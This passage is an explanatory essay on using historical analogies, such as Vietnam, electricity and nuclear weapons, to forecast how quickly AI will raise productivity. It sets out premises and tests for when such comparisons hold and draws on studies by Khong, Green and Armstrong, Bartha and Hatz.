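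Khong argues that leaders use analogies to help them choose a policy, not only to justify one they have already chosen, as some historians think. He says officials use an analogy to work out what kind of situation they face, how much is at stake and what they might do, and then to judge whether each option would succeed, whether it would be right and what dangers it would bring. To test this, he compared the lessons officials drew from past cases with the options they chose, using records of private meetings and interviews with Ball and other participants.

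Khong concludes that the three analogies that mattered most were Munich, the Korean War and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Munich could explain why officials thought they had to fight, but not how they chose to fight. Korea had more specific lessons. The United States had saved South Korea from a northern invasion, which suggested that intervention could work. But China had entered that war when American troops approached its border, which suggested that a full attack on North Vietnam would be dangerous. Johnson sent a large army and limited the bombing, which fits both lessons.

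Ball thought Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had beaten a modern European army, was the better comparison. In an October 1964 memorandum, he had listed the problems with the Korean comparison. Unlike South Vietnam, South Korea had a stable government in 1950. Its people had not already been through nearly 20 years of war, and they faced an open invasion rather than a slow infiltration. His colleagues kept the Korean analogy even though they had good reasons to drop it nine months before the July meeting.

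Khong explains this with research on how people process information. People tend to choose cases that come easily to mind and look similar on the surface. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state in 1965, had been in charge of East Asian affairs at the State Department during the Korean War, so Korea was an obvious case for him. People then use the analogy to fill gaps in what they know and give too little weight to facts that don't fit it. Executives who lived through the dot-com crash may well use it to think about AI in the same way.

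Khong's use of private records makes it harder to dismiss the analogies as public relations. But officials also try to persuade each other in private, and Lodge spoke at the end of an argument he wanted to win. The documents can show that the Korean analogy fitted the decision, but not that Johnson would have decided differently without it.

Such studies also don't show how often analogies mislead. According to Khong, the historian Ernest May found that American policymakers' analogies had almost always misguided them. Khong gives the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an exception. President John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike partly because he feared repeating the mistakes of 1914 and did not want to seem to be launching another Pearl Harbor. Historians study decisions that had important results, so their examples can't be used to calculate a success rate. Calculating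 one requires a set of forecasts with checkable outcomes.

### An experiment on structured analogies

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts. In one, artists had occupied a Dutch museum to demand more government support. The experts did not know how the conflicts had ended, and chose from a short list of possible decisions.

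Some experts used their judgement without any set method. Others listed similar cases, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched each case's outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then worked out the forecast from these answers, for example by taking the outcome of the highest-rated case, so the experts could not list cases and then ignore them.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
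|---|---|
| Chance | about 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, experts with at least two cases and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Experts who worked together did no better than those who worked alone. Green and Armstrong do not show that having two cases or direct experience caused the 60% accuracy, because they did not assign experts to that group at random. People who can think of several similar conflicts and have been involved in one may simply know more. The samples were also small. With about 60 forecasts, an observed rate of 46% is compatible with a true rate from about a third to nearly 60%.

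Role-playing predicted the same conflicts better than analogies did. When volunteers acted out the parties, about 62% of their decisions matched what had really happened.

The experiment gives some reason to think that analogies help if people use them methodically, but AI's spread is much harder to predict. The conflicts involved a few parties and a few possible outcomes, and similar disputes happen often. Someone forecasting how long AI will take to raise productivity has to choose from a continuous range of years and has few past cases to use.

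A weighted average would also be sensitive to the ratings. Suppose a panel rates steam, electricity and computers at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 for their similarity to AI. Weighting their delays of 100, 40 and 24 years by these ratings gives an average of 39 years. If the panel swaps the ratings for steam and computers, the average is 70 years. Experts who already know the delays could adjust their ratings to get the answer they want, so one group should choose and rate the cases and another should look up the outcomes.

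### Lists, causes and mechanisms

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a Harvard course for officials on the uses of history, and published their methods in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They recommend first sorting the facts of the present situation into what is known, unclear and presumed, then writing down how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs, before discussing what to do.

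One of Neustadt and May's cases is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a virus that experts thought was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people had the vaccine, but no epidemic came, and the government stopped the programme after some people developed a paralysing illness. The likeness to 1918 was real, but doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many people in 1918, and nobody had found the virus spreading outside the base. Neustadt and May also recommend asking, as the public health professor Russell Alexander did at the time, what new information would make people change their minds.

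We know roughly how many American workers use AI at work and for how many hours, but it is unclear how much more they produce. People who compare AI to electricity usually presume that firms must reorganise before they gain much. Listing this as a presumption helps keep readers from mistaking it for a known fact, but a list does not show which difference matters. Ball's memorandum, which was much like one of these lists, changed nothing.

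The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy, first requires the person making the argument to state how the shared features lead, in the source case, to the feature they want to infer. This connection may be a mathematical proof or a strong correlation, but for historical delays it will usually be causal. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case. The analogy fails if the target case lacks something essential to the connection, which Bartha calls a critical disanalogy.

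Judges reason in a similar way. In 1932 Britain's highest court held a manufacturer liable after a woman fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, because the maker should have foreseen the harm and the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court applied the same principle to engineers whose careless repairs had caused a lift to collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a worker injured by a faulty crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the fault. His case was different because the first decision depended on the customer's inability to check, not because a crane is obviously less like ginger beer than a lift is.

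Some likenesses count against the conclusion of an analogy. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes and inferred that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is cold, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is weaker for Mars today despite the closer resemblance. Electricity and AI have a likeness of this kind. Customers can buy both from a large supplier over a network. In American factories, cheap power from outside suppliers helped electric motors spread, so this likeness is a reason to expect AI to spread sooner.

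Norton would reject any general test because he thinks each analogy depends on its own particular facts. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, calls Norton's model minimalist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha objects that it gives us no useful criteria for most analogies, since the fact that would justify the argument is often the one in dispute. Norton's view is still a useful warning that Bartha's test only shows which facts to look for. We need other evidence to find out, for example, how long a hospital takes to change its procedures.

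Qadri and colleagues propose describing the technology in more detail by asking where in human life it acts, on what principle it works there, and what physical or computational mechanism carries this out. The telegraph shortened the time between an event and a news report, but in commodity markets it reorganised trading and made new forms of speculation possible. An analogy with "the telegraph" is therefore unclear until we know which use it refers to. A library card catalogue and a web search engine use different mechanisms but work on the same principle, because both point to a source, whereas a language model composes an answer from patterns in its training data.

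This description makes it easier to apply their distinction between the effects of a mechanism and those of circumstances, such as institutions. Electric power could travel through a wire, so each machine could have its own motor wherever people used electricity. But the date when most American factories benefited depended on power companies, lenders and the life of old equipment. With AI, the mechanism lets a company copy a trained model cheaply, but whether a hospital lets its doctors rely on the copy depends on insurers and courts. Most delays come from circumstances, so they need not recur.

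It is not always clear whether an obstacle to adoption comes from the technology itself or from people's decisions about it. Qadri and colleagues ask whether AI's design unavoidably makes it hard to see how it reaches its answers, or whether this is partly because companies choose not to publish training data or invest in ways of inspecting models. If hospitals adopt AI slowly because they can't check it, how long the delay lasts depends on the answer.

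### Does electricity show that AI will take decades?

"AI will take decades because electricity did" is too short to test. The full argument needs four premises:

1. American factories gained little from electricity for about 40 years.
2. They gained so late because they first had to make complementary changes.
3. Firms need similar changes before they gain much from AI.
4. Those changes will take about as long for AI as they did for electricity.

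The slogan states only the first, which is fairly secure if we count from Edison's power station.

Premise 2 is the causal link that Bartha asks for. The history supports it, but several things held factories back, and not all of them have a counterpart today.

| Cause of delay in factories | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Steam engines and shafts still worked | Weak: most offices already have suitable computers |
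| Cheap outside power arrived late | Weak: anyone online can buy access, though heavy use is expensive |
| Toolmakers still built machines for belts | Partial: suppliers must adapt software and records for AI |
| Owners had to redesign buildings and work | Strong for jobs and procedures, weak for buildings |

Old equipment alone could have caused a long delay in the switch to electricity. If factories replaced their engines and shafts evenly over 30 years, half would still have had the old ones after 15 years, even if every owner understood electricity. This cause mostly doesn't apply to AI, which is a critical difference for the part of the argument that depends on old equipment.

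Programmers write much more code with AI but release only a little more software, which is good evidence for premise 3. The history of computers also supports it. Paul David compared computers with dynamos in 1990, about five years before American productivity growth picked up. His analogy passed a test whose result he could not have known in advance, which few historical analogies have done. But the delay was shorter than it was for electricity, and the faster growth lasted only a decade.

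The conclusion therefore depends on premise 4. Without it, the argument shows only that there will be some delay, which hardly anyone disputes. Electricity can't support this premise, because it shows how long Americans took to rebuild factories around 1900, and the premise needs evidence about how quickly today's organisations change. One software company relaxed human review of its code within about a year, while air traffic control has kept its old technology for decades. The premise looks doubtful for software companies and quite plausible for hospitals, courts and public agencies.

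As a rough calculation, suppose that half of electricity's 40-year delay came from old equipment and half from reorganising work. If AI avoids the first half but reorganising takes as long as before, the gains would arrive after 20 years, in about 2042 counting from ChatGPT's release. If firms also reorganise twice as fast, the gains would arrive in about 2032. Neither date is a forecast, because the causes overlapped and nobody has measured their shares.

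Someone can reject premise 4 without expecting fast change, because a critical difference can make the target case slower as well as faster. AI faces obstacles that electric motors did not, such as uncertainty about who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

Researchers who compare AI to nuclear technology have faced most of these problems in a single case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In these works, researchers point out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do enormous harm. But they recognise that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers.

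Hatz defends the analogy against the common criticism that these differences make it useless, arguing that many researchers use it in ways that don't require a close likeness. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe more precisely how rivalry over AI differs. Others look for policies that would fail. Copying the nuclear inspection system, for example, would probably not work because software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Researchers also use the history to show that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously, including international control of atomic energy. One example is enough to show that something is possible, but forecasting how long it will take requires far more evidence.

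"The nuclear analogy" also covers many different comparisons. Some researchers study the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945. Others study arms treaties, power station safety or liability law. Researchers mostly studied the 1940s at first, but now more often use later treaties and regulation. Hatz suggests that AI may be changing so fast that the most relevant comparison changes before researchers finish studying it.

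One of the 43 works, by the philosopher Toby Ord, bears directly on how fast AI could spread between rivals. Ord examined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and found that Soviet spies had obtained key ideas despite its strict security. He inferred that a leading AI laboratory's ideas would also leak, and that its competitors would stay close behind. The comparison holds if the leaked ideas helped the Soviet Union and something similar is possible now, even if AI doesn't resemble a bomb. The argument is stronger for AI because AI is software. The Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium after stealing a bomb design, while a thief who copies a trained model has the finished product, though running it still requires computers.

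The review also has a selection problem, because Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. A researcher who studied the analogy, found nothing useful and recommended nothing would not be among the 43. The review is therefore good evidence of how people use the analogy but weaker evidence of how often it helps. Hatz also reports that several of the researchers acknowledge there is only one nuclear age to learn from, and that nobody can rerun it to see what would have happened under different decisions.

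### Can anyone forecast without history?

Some sceptics think that no past case fits AI well enough to be useful. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that historical analogy is intrinsically flawed, because the reasoning has the same structure and weaknesses whether someone is choosing a restaurant or deciding to invade Iraq. A more specific argument builds on oliviahelens's point that AI does some of the thinking itself. If earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to work out how to use them, a technology that can work this out for itself would not be delayed for that reason. More examples of slow technologies would not answer this argument, because they would all differ from AI in the same critical way.

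If AI becomes able to reorganise work without people, this is a good reason to distrust past delays as a guide. It is a weaker reason for the systems in use now, which still depend on people to approve, check and pay for what they do.

It is also hard to forecast without using history. Someone who predicts that AI will do most office work by 2030 must assume how fast managers will hand over tasks, and that assumption can only come from how managers have behaved before. Someone who extends a line of benchmark scores is using AI's own last few years as the reference class. Even Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence to outdo every human organisation, used wartime factories and SpaceX to estimate how fast it could convert the economy. An unstated comparison is harder to criticise than a stated one and may be worse. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts* makes the related point that people predicting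 wars need to know how often such events usually happen before they add the special facts of a case.

The reply shows that we can't avoid comparisons, but not that electricity is a good one. A sceptic could accept the reply and still replace the famous revolutions with smaller cases, such as how long hospitals take to adopt a new procedure or firms take to replace their accounting software. There are thousands of these cases, including many failures, and researchers can choose them by a fixed rule. They would not show how large AI's eventual effects will be, but they could provide much better evidence for premise 4 than one story about factories.

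The choice of reference class also matters less as evidence about AI accumulates. Suppose one forecaster starts with a 10% chance that AI will transform most industries within ten years, and another starts with 50%. If they then see evidence that is nine times as likely if the transformation is coming as if it isn't, their estimates should rise to 50% and 90%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength should raise them to 90% and 99%. Little of the evidence so far is that strong. For example, the flat profit figures in McKinsey's survey are about equally likely under either outcome, so they should barely change either forecaster's estimate.
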